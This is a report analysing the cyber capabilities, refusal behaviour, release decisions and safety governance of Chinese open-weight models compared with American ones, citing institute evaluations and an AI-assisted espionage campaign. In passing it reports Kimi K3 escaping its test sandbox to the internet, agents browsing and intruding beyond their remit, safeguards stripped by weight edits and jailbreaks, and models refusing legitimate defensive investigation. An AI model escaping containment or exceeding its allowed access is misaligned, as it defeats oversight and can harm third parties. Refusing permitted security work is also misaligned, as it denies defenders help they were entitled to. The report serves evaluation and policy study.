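| DeepSeek V3.1 | Cybench | 40.0 | GPT-5: 73.5; Opus 4: 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench | 40.0 | GPT-5: 73.5; Opus 4: 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CVE-Bench | 50.5 | GPT-5: 65.6; Opus 4: 66.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (estimate) | GPT-5.5: 71; Opus 4.6: 46 |
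| GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | GPT-5.5: 70.5; Mythos Preview: 65.6; Opus 4.8: 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 21.4 | Mythos Preview: 57.2; GPT-5.5: 40.7; Opus 4.8: 38.1 |
| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | 32 | GLM-5.2: 24 |

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores using a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

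In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure is more credible because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so developers could hardly have trained their models on them. The cyber score is weaker evidence because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks. CAISI published no refusal test for V4 Pro.

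CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards as well as ability. For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with service-layer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its weights, with no such safeguards. All the models still had the refusals they were trained to make. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

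GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it, but when software searched for new attacks, it held out for less time than the American hosted models.

CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. They again switched off the American models' service-layer safeguards. One of the two tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The model earns points for each stage of an attack, from crashing the engine to running code of its choice. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent without ever reaching the final stage, which the strongest models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

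The other test was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, an attacker who could try ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the first attempt.

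Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. During a cybersecurity test in Britain, it also left its test environment and reached the internet but did no direct harm there, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026).

### How AISI measures the gap in months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose weights are private. This is the institute's first public estimate of the gap, which it had measured at six to ten months in 2025.

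AISI gives an open-weight model a set of cyber tasks, finds the leading closed model with the most similar results, and counts the months between the two release dates. It used two kinds of task. The first was a set of 70 short exercises, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts per model at each. A data analyst might manage the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 usually need ten years' experience in security. The second was long attacks on simulated networks, mainly one called The Last Ones, with ten runs per model.

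| Open-weight model | Task | Closest result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short exercises | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 70 short exercises | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |

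The two ends of the "four to seven months" range are GLM-5.2's results on different kinds of task, not a margin of error. V4-Pro's result on the simulated network falls outside the range, because Sonnet 4.5 was already seven months old and was not among the best closed models even at release. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts V4-Pro's short-exercise result between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5, which would also make its gap somewhat longer than five months.

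AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. A model may also get stuck on a long attack because it loses track of the plan, not because it lacks hacking skill. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern, with GLM-5.2 doing better on short technical tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended searches for flaws in real software.

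The figure applies only to cyber attacks, because AISI tested nothing else. A developer can improve one ability much faster than others, for example by training a model mostly on code. In CAISI's tests of cyber ability, GLM-5.2 matched a model that was four months older, but across all subjects it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months for general ability, based on other organisations' data. Neither figure measures how much an open-weight model could help someone make a pathogen.

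A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, yet Mythos scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Anthropic found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, launched in August, produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once.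 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

Cost matters too, because an attacker can repeat a cheap attempt many times. AISI estimates that a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though V4-Pro would usually get less far on each attempt.

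### What GLM-5.2 refused

The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which involve knowledge useful for both research and weapons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

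CAISI's results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that had a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. It still refused most when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose.

Ten tasks is a small sample, since a model that refused one such task in five would still accept all ten about 11 per cent of the time. SaferAI's result makes chance a less likely explanation. Together the two tests suggest that GLM-5.2 reacts more to the stated purpose of a request than to the work itself. It would seldom refuse an attacker who left out the purpose, but it can also give security researchers useful help.

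CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models it tested, but many more than the American ones. This is compatible with SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, because the two organisations asked different questions. SaferAI's finding therefore doesn't extend to every question about biology.

The open-weight models AISI tested rarely refused its requests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short exercise, and the testers asked again. Irregular reported no refusals from GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request from The Straits Times for comment on Irregular's findings.

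### When refusals stop mattering

What a model can do, how often it refuses and whether users can remove the refusals are separate questions. Suppose testers give three hypothetical models the same 100 harmful tasks, and each model is as likely to refuse an easy task as a hard one.

| Invented model | Tasks it can solve | Refusal rate | Solved as released | Solved after a user removes the refusals |
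|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, open weights | 40 | 90% | 4 | 38 |
| Finch, open weights | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Osprey, hosted only | 60 | 95% | 3 | Users cannot alter it |

Finch does worst in a refusal test, and Crane looks much safer. But Crane is almost four times as useful as Finch to someone willing to modify the weights, even though the modification slightly reduces its ability. Osprey is the most capable of the three but solves the fewest harmful tasks for its users, though a good jailbreak could change that.

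Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 suggests that Crane's last column is realistic. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers altered the weights so that the model refused less but still performed most of its normal tasks. Altering the weights was not always necessary. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. CAISI describes its own refusal results as a lower bound because it changed only the prompts and not the weights.

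Refusals in an open-weight model still stop people who use it through a hosting company or do not know how to alter it. But one skilled person can remove the refusals and share the altered copy. For the most capable open-weight models, the ability score is therefore a better guide to the worst case than the refusal rate.

### The interests of American evaluators

American officials have given some grounds for the CAC's complaint that foreign test reports are misleading. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the 2025 DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China.

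CAISI's findings don't consistently serve any interest a rival might have in making Chinese models look weak, to help American companies sell theirs, or dangerous, to justify restrictions. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and refused most openly malicious requests.

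The British results support CAISI's findings on ability. The two institutes tested GLM-5.2 on different cyber tasks, and both found it level with Opus 4.6. Their estimates of V4 Pro's lag, eight months from CAISI and five from AISI, are closer than they look because CAISI's covers five fields. AISI's estimate for long cyber attacks, more than seven months, is close to CAISI's figure. The British results are not fully independent confirmation, since Britain is an American ally and the institutes work together, but AISI had no obvious reason to copy an American estimate.

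Chinese sources have reported similar results on safeguards. DeepSeek, in its paper on R1, and CAICT, in its coding tests, both reported successful prompt attacks, and Concordia AI rated GPT and Claude models as low-risk. *A Safety Report* (2026), led by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first on standard safety tests, with safe answers 91.59 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro close behind at 88.06 per cent. These results support CAISI's finding of a weakness, but they do not confirm the American percentages, since the questions and models differ.

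Anthropic has a more direct commercial interest, because it sells closed models that compete with the cheaper GLM-5.3. But Anthropic's warning about the model's abilities matches Z.ai's own account. In the model description that noze carries, Z.ai wrote that cyber ability had developed "faster than we expected".

The objection applies more strongly to CAISI's comparison of safeguards. CAISI tested the public versions of the American models, with the developers' filters on, but tested GLM-5.2 as downloaded weights without added filters. That is the right test for someone who runs the weights themselves, but it may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's hosted service. CAISI acknowledges that tests through the Chinese companies' APIs could give different results. It could resolve this by sending the same 30 malicious requests and ten exploit tasks to Z.ai's API, and by testing the downloaded weights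 of an American model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, without added filters.

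## Release decisions and recorded misuse in 2026

Chinese developers launched five prominent models between July and November 2026 and became more careful about releasing model weights during that period. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July without announcing any safety measures. By November, Moonshot and Tencent had removed hacking material from their training data, and Alibaba was offering its flagship only as a hosted service.

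| Model and developer | Announced | What the developer held back or reduced | Stated reason | Safety results published | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | 16 July | Weights, for 11 days | No safety reason reported | Only by outside testers | Published 27 July |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | 14 August | Weights, for about two weeks | Its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws | Cyber scores | Published in August |
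| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | 23 October | Cyber training data; weights, for 12 days | To avoid pushing cyber ability further with open weights | Cyber scores with and without the removed data | Published 4 November |
| Hy4, Tencent | 4 November | Training data on cyber attacks | To lower the risk of cyber attacks and harmful biology | Conclusions without scores; a report promised | Promised within days |
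| Qwen4-Max, Alibaba | 16 November | Weights | None reported for keeping them back | No model card or technical report at launch | Not published; smaller models promised |

### What a two-week delay can do

Moonshot set the release date for Kimi K3's weights before any outside tester had reported on the model. On 23 July the British and American institutes said that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, and Forkast (2026) noted that the weights were due four days later. Moonshot released them on schedule. It also published some of its software for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder, though *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls the licence restrictive. The institutes had found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking, which is a fair argument for publishing it, but Moonshot would have had little time to act on a worse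 result.

Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3 and Z.ai waited about 14 with GLM-5.3, so the length of a delay is a poor guide to safety. What the company does during the delay matters more. According to Axios, Z.ai said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls, and it let only selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws if their maintainers asked. Ding and Anderson add that Z.ai warned affected organisations before it published the weights.

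Two weeks is a short time to repair software, since security researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days before they publish a flaw. Four days into the delay, almost all the findings in Z.ai's ledger were still under embargo. If maintainers had not repaired most of them by the end of August, anyone with the weights and enough hardware could have used GLM-5.3 to find the same flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the published model.

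### Hacking skill removed before release

Moonshot found that its new model became better at hacking as the company scaled up the later stages of training. It attributed this to security material in the training data and cyber tasks in reinforcement learning, so it removed both from the open-weight version, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It then ran an internal test based on recently discovered flaws in the Linux kernel and two widely used programs for running JavaScript.

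| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

"Reduced" therefore means worse than the model would otherwise have been. Kimi K3.1 Pro solves almost two and a half times as many tasks as Kimi K3, which Moonshot had published three months earlier. In the results that IT之家 reprints, the new model also scores 74.7 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4 for GLM-5.3, 91 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

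The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own figures it succeeded, but a model just short of GPT-6 Astra would also have met that aim. The removal did lower Kimi K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open-weight model to below it on this test, which would matter under DeepSeek's release tiers.

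Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these figures. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights are on Hugging Face, so other testers can measure the released model's hacking ability, but not how much Moonshot reduced that ability, because the version that scored 90.5 per cent is not public.

Removing material from the training data should hold up better than teaching a model to refuse, because a user would need both the missing material and enough computing power to train a very large model on it to restore the knowledge. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk.

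Tencent went further in limiting Hy4's training data. It kept security material on finding and fixing flaws but excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 would give attackers more help and concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards* adds that Hy4 knows a good deal of biology but is less able than the most advanced models to design open-ended experiments.

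Tencent gave these conclusions without scores and promised to release a report on its safety tests with the weights. Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4* says the download was due within days, but the launch coverage cannot show whether Tencent met that schedule. The report will show how much the exclusions achieved only if it compares Hy4 with a version trained on the excluded material, as Moonshot did with its own model.

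A month before the launch, Tencent disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. Researchers said that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Alibaba's map service, Amap. Tencent said that its own Hunyuan models were not involved and that it had found no deliberate targeting. It promised to control agents' internet access more tightly. The incident was minor, but unlike any of those in the developers' technical papers, it reached another company's service.

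### Why the companies held back

Alibaba has the clearest commercial motive for closing its models. It is aiming for $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, and a developer who can download the best Qwen model has less reason to pay Alibaba to run it. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) traces the change to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max became the company's first major model without open weights. Every flagship it launched over the following months was also available only through its API. Alibaba began closing its best models a year before the draft export controls, and it also closed newer versions of its Wan video generator, which is of little use for breaking into a network.

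Cheung and Wang report that in January 2026 Chinese media described a dispute at Alibaba between the technical team, which wanted to publish weights in full, and management, which cared more about API revenue. The security measures that Alibaba added to Qwen4-Max suggest that it was also worried about misuse, but it would probably have withheld the weights even without that concern. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* notes that Alibaba promised smaller open models without giving their names, sizes or a date.

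Z.ai's commercial interest mostly favors publishing its models. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said that publishing a model makes a company famous and brings in some API business. He added that a closed Chinese developer would not get into the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". Z.ai therefore loses attention when it delays a release. If only its security partners could use GLM-5.3 during the two-week delay, it also gave up ordinary sales. That makes the delay better evidence of concern about misuse than Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, although announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also effective advertising.

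The draft export controls appeared on 16 October, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had filtered two stages of training and had a second version for comparison, so the work very likely began before the draft was published. But Moonshot may have known that controls were coming. Officials had been consulting companies on the draft since the first half of the year, according to a state media account cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). In early July, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Z.ai therefore had a reason to look careful in August, before the draft was published.

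The draft does less to explain why a company would keep its weights closed. Within a week of its publication, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the interim rules. MiniMax said this covered the open release of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) describes this as a registration, although some headlines called it approval, and notes that the state media report named no models or destinations. Moonshot then published Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, while the interim rules were in force. Alibaba could probably have published Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion, under the same rules.

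The threat of American sanctions is the weakest explanation for Moonshot's curbs. Just Security reports that Moonshot denied the American charge that it had distilled Kimi K3, and that Nathan Lambert thought the dates left too little time for Anthropic's Fable 5 to have been the source. Beijing vowed to retaliate if sanctions were imposed, according to Semafor. Removing hacking data would not answer an accusation of copying, though the curbs might still help Moonshot if Washington regulated open models because of their abilities, which it appeared to be considering in August. Moonshot also kept publishing weights after the threats, so they can't have influenced it much.

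Concern about misuse fits the timing of Moonshot's decisions fairly well. The company published Kimi K3, which was well behind the frontier, without any such measure, but intervened when K3's successor came close to the frontier. Concern about misuse also fits Tencent's work on biology, which the draft export controls do not readily explain because their bans are aimed at cyber attacks and sensitive settings. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would become strong enough to do real harm.

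Dated records would help to separate these motives by showing whether Moonshot decided to filter its data before it heard about the export rules. If a company removed hacking skill from the weights it sends abroad but kept it in the version it sells in China, the export rules would be the more likely reason. If the ministry drops or narrows the ban in the final catalogue, a company that keeps filtering is not doing it to satisfy the ministry. Alibaba's release of older flagships would point to sales if it publishes Qwen4-Max as soon as a successor replaces it, and to caution if it publishes the model after a safety assessment with stated results.

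### DeepSeek's model in an espionage campaign

On 29 October the American security company CrowdStrike reported on a China-linked hacking group it calls Vapor Panda. Starting on 17 October, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The group used ARTEX, a Chinese program that directs AI agents, running mainly on a DeepSeek model. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecoms companies, and American defence, nuclear and semiconductor firms.

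A person directed the campaign. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator gave the agents orders in Chinese, including to extract administrators' passwords and find Windows computers that lacked CrowdStrike's protection software. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* explains that the agents could pursue several routes into a network at once and switch when one failed. A human intruder types up to 40 commands an hour, according to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, while ARTEX sometimes issued more than 1,500.

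Such attacks are also cheap. In one intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $2,800 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's list price of $2 per million input tokens. DeepSeek is generally cheaper than Kimi.

CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 of the targets, but it had only moderate confidence in some of these cases. For nine organisations, it confirmed what the attackers did after breaking in, and those cases are serious even without the larger figure. CrowdStrike also sells the kind of software it recommends as a defence, so it has an interest in reporting a high total.

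Microsoft had already linked ARTEX to another Chinese group, Storm-0940. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

The case's implications for open weights are less clear because the two English accounts do not specify whether Vapor Panda downloaded a DeepSeek model or used one through an API. If the group used DeepSeek's own service, the company had records of the requests and could have closed the accounts, so the failure would be in its monitoring. If the group ran the weights on its own machines, DeepSeek could not have seen or stopped the activity. Nothing in these accounts suggests that DeepSeek knew about the campaign. The attackers also used a second commercial model, according to Amar Ujala's *AI बना साइबर जासूसी का हथियार*, so DeepSeek's model may not have been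 essential. CrowdStrike could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing which version of the model the group used and where it ran.

### The argument over open weights

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticizes much of the reaction to Kimi K3 for focusing on who was winning the AI race. An attacker's use of one Chinese model and a victim's use of another give a better idea of what is at stake.

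Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, used GLM-5.2 to investigate it after American models refused to help. The company ran the model itself, so it did not have to send evidence about its own security to an outside supplier.

Hosted models could meet part of this need. Anthropic, for example, gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. But an organisation has to be selected before an attack begins, and a small hospital is unlikely to be chosen. Open weights are available to both defenders and attackers without vetting.

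Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3, calling it an "open shield". Open models do help organisations find flaws, but someone still has to fix every flaw an attacker could use, and old systems often have no one maintaining them.

Openness has another advantage for foreign users who worry about sending data to China. According to Semafor, the China technology expert Samm Sacks argues that the risk depends on who owns and operates the server, not who made the model. James Landay of Stanford, who is more cautious, told Scientific American that a model with an obscure history might "phone home" with its users' data. An organisation can prevent that by running the model on machines with no internet connection. None of this protects third parties from attacks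 that use the same model.

Uren, writing in Lawfare, expects Beijing to eventually restrict the release of very capable open-weight models because people will use them for hacking that embarrasses the Communist Party. The Vapor Panda campaign is a poor test of that forecast. A group linked to China carried it out against foreign governments and companies, so the Party may have found it less embarrassing than an attack on a Chinese bank.

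OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI sells hosted models, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, suggested that the threat might be overstated and cited Kimi K3's weak results in July. That reassurance is now out of date because, by Moonshot's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than Kimi K3, even with the cyber data removed.

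Neither case shows what would have happened without the Chinese models. Vapor Panda had been active since 2021 and would presumably have attacked some of the same ministries by hand. Hugging Face would probably also have finished its investigation, but in days instead of hours. In both cases, the model mainly made the work faster. Speed helps an attacker with 200 targets more than it helps a defender with one network, unless many defenders use the same tools before the attackers arrive. That is the best argument for giving security teams early access, as Z.ai did, and for extending it beyond two weeks.

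Removing offensive skills also makes a model less useful to defenders, because investigators need much of the same knowledge as intruders to understand how a break-in happened. Tencent excluded material on testing systems for weaknesses, which security teams do routinely. If Hugging Face had had to rely on a model trained like Hy4, the model might have complied with its requests but analyzed the attack less well. Tencent could check this by testing Hy4 on records of real break-ins and include the results in its promised report.

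## How emerging developers compare with the largest

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek have more money or a wider reach than the eight emerging developers, but there is only weak public evidence that they do more about safety or publish more about it. DeepSeek appears to be the only developer with a published risk policy. However, the emerging developers Moonshot and Z.ai have published figures on how well their models hack, which ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei do not seem to have done.

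### Six questions for fourteen developers

The table shows how each company releases its models, who is responsible for safety there, whether it has published a risk policy or safety results for a named model, which pledges it has signed, and who outside the company has tested its models. The six largest developers come first. "Not found" means no public evidence was found, though some may exist.

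| Developer | Release of models | Who answers for safety | Risk policy | Safety results for a named model | Pledges | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Flagship hosted, smaller models open | Qwen team and company security team | Not found | Shortcuts taken by Qwen-Turbo | AIIA | CAICT, Concordia AI |
| ByteDance | Flagships hosted | Data and safety department | Not found | Not found | Not found | Fudan-led team |
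| Tencent | Open weights | Not found | Not found | Hy4, conclusions without scores | AIIA | Concordia AI |
| Baidu | Open weights for ERNIE 5.5 | Not found | Not found | Not found | AIIA | Not found |
| Huawei | Some open weights | Not found | Not found | Not found | AIIA | Not found |
| DeepSeek | Open weights, with conditions since December 2026 | Ethics committee | Published | R1 | AIIA | CAISI, AISI, CAICT, Concordia AI, Fangcun AI |
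| Moonshot AI | Open weights after a short delay | Not found | Not found | Kimi K2; Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not found | CAISI, AISI, Neo Research |
| Z.ai | Staged release, then open weights | Ethics committee and security committee | Not found | GLM-5.3, cyber scores | Seoul, AIIA | CAISI, AISI, CAICT, SaferAI, Irregular |
| MiniMax | Open weights for some models | Not found | Not found | Not found | Seoul, joined later | Concordia AI |
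| StepFun | Some open weights | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Xiaomi | Open weights | Not found | Not found | MiMo-V2.6, described cases | Not found | Not found |
| Meituan | Open weights in 2025 | Not found | Not found | LongCat-Flash-Chat | Not found | Not found |
| Xiaohongshu | Open weights in 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Ant Group | Open weights in 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

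The pledge column is the least reliable, because most accounts of the AIIA's pledges name only the best-known signatories. Some companies marked "not found" may well have signed.

Three of the six largest developers and four of the eight emerging ones have published some safety result for a named model. The counts fall to two of six and three of eight if we exclude the results from Tencent, which gave no scores, and Xiaomi, which described cases without saying how common they were. Neither comparison suggests a real difference, and the groups are so small that a single new paper could put either one ahead.

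The result also depends on which group includes DeepSeek. If it counted as an emerging developer, the emerging group would have the only published risk policy.

### Safety organisation at the largest developers

ByteDance has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety. According to TechNode, it sits alongside Seed, which builds the models; Flow, which builds AI apps; and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Concordia AI still described the department as new in mid-October 2026.

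The department mostly works on data, despite its name. It grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. It finds training data, generates synthetic data, cleans the material, sets standards and checks quality. TechNode's list of the department's duties does not include dangerous-capability evaluations or the power to stop a release.

Control of the data can still matter a great deal for safety. Suppose Seed wants more code to make its next model a better programmer, and the department finds a forum with excellent code and thousands of working attacks. The department can take everything, remove the attacks or leave the forum alone. That choice affects the model's hacking ability before anyone trains it to refuse a request. Moonshot and Tencent made similar choices for their autumn models, so a company copying them would need a team much like this department.

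The department has to supply Seed with as much good data as possible and also decide what Seed should not have, and these duties can conflict. Because the department ranks equally with Seed, it may find it easier to refuse Seed's requests than if it reported to the head of Seed, but only ByteDance knows whether it ever does.

The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba has a "two-layered safety strategy", in which one team works on the Qwen models and the company's security team provides the other layer. People who download the models' open weights get only the Qwen team's protections.

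Much less is public about Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. All three promised in the AIIA commitments to set up teams to manage risk, and the ethics review measures of spring 2026 require companies like them to have a review committee. So each very probably has people responsible for safety, but outsiders cannot easily find out who they are, how many there are or whether they can delay a launch.

Tencent, at least, has disclosed some of its safety work. It had specialists who could judge whether Hy4 would help with cyber attacks or harmful biology, and someone there had the authority to keep hacking material out of the training data. Baidu and Huawei helped draft the national standard for the filing test, which suggests they have staff who know content control well. Testing whether a model can break into a network takes a different skill. Huawei's Pangu models mainly serve industry, so a failure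 in a factory or a mine may be the more pressing concern for the company.

### Committees at Z.ai, results at Moonshot

Z.ai's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) gives the fullest public account by any emerging developer of how it organises its safety work. The report, Z.ai's first of this kind, covers 2025, and the board approved it in March 2026. The Hong Kong stock exchange's listing rules include a code for such reports.

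An ethics review committee has overall responsibility for reviewing Z.ai's models. It examines a project before development starts and again before the service launches. A separate committee handles security and compliance, with sub-committees for data security, information security and personal information. Z.ai also has written procedures for updating and retiring models, and is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

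Much of the work described in the report is content control. People who label training data follow rules based on "core socialist values", and Z.ai gives mainstream media more weight in the training data to strengthen "positive values". Its filters use a list of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, compared with the 10,000 suggested in the filing standard. A "Blue Team" attacks the company's own defences, and Z.ai updates the list and its security policies as it learns more. Z.ai says its filters are also meant to stop people from using its models for cyber attacks.

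Z.ai also has "red lines", but they limit what customers may do, whereas those in a frontier risk framework such as DeepSeek's policy concern what a model is able to do. Z.ai forbids the use of its technology to develop lethal autonomous weapons or surveillance that violates citizens' privacy. It enforces these limits through user agreements and technical restrictions, which work on a hosted service but have almost no effect on someone with their own copy of the weights. The weapons rule is also sensitive because American officials accuse leading Chinese AI companies of military ties, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny, according to the Future of Life Institute.

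The institute concluded in July that Z.ai had "no clear governance structure". This is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's two committees and many written procedures, unless the reviewers had not seen the report or did not think it was enough. The second explanation is plausible because Z.ai does not name the members of its ethics committee or say how many projects the committee reviewed, changed or rejected in 2025. Approval before launch implies that the committee can reject a project, but readers can't tell whether it has ever done so.

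Z.ai spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, but its sections on ethics and security do not include how much of that went to safety or how many people work on it. They list three training sessions on data security and customer privacy that year, with 32 attendances in total. In November 2025 the company also held drills for a data breach, tampering with core data, a database intrusion and phishing. These are sensible drills for any software company, but none covered a model that turned out to be dangerously good at hacking, which Z.ai faced nine months later with GLM-5.3.

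Moonshot, by contrast, has published more about its models than about the people who check them. Its July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 included a safety evaluation in which an automated tool attacked Kimi K2 and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba with harmful requests. The launch page for Kimi K3 a year later had no safety results. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro with cyber scores for versions trained with and without hacking material.

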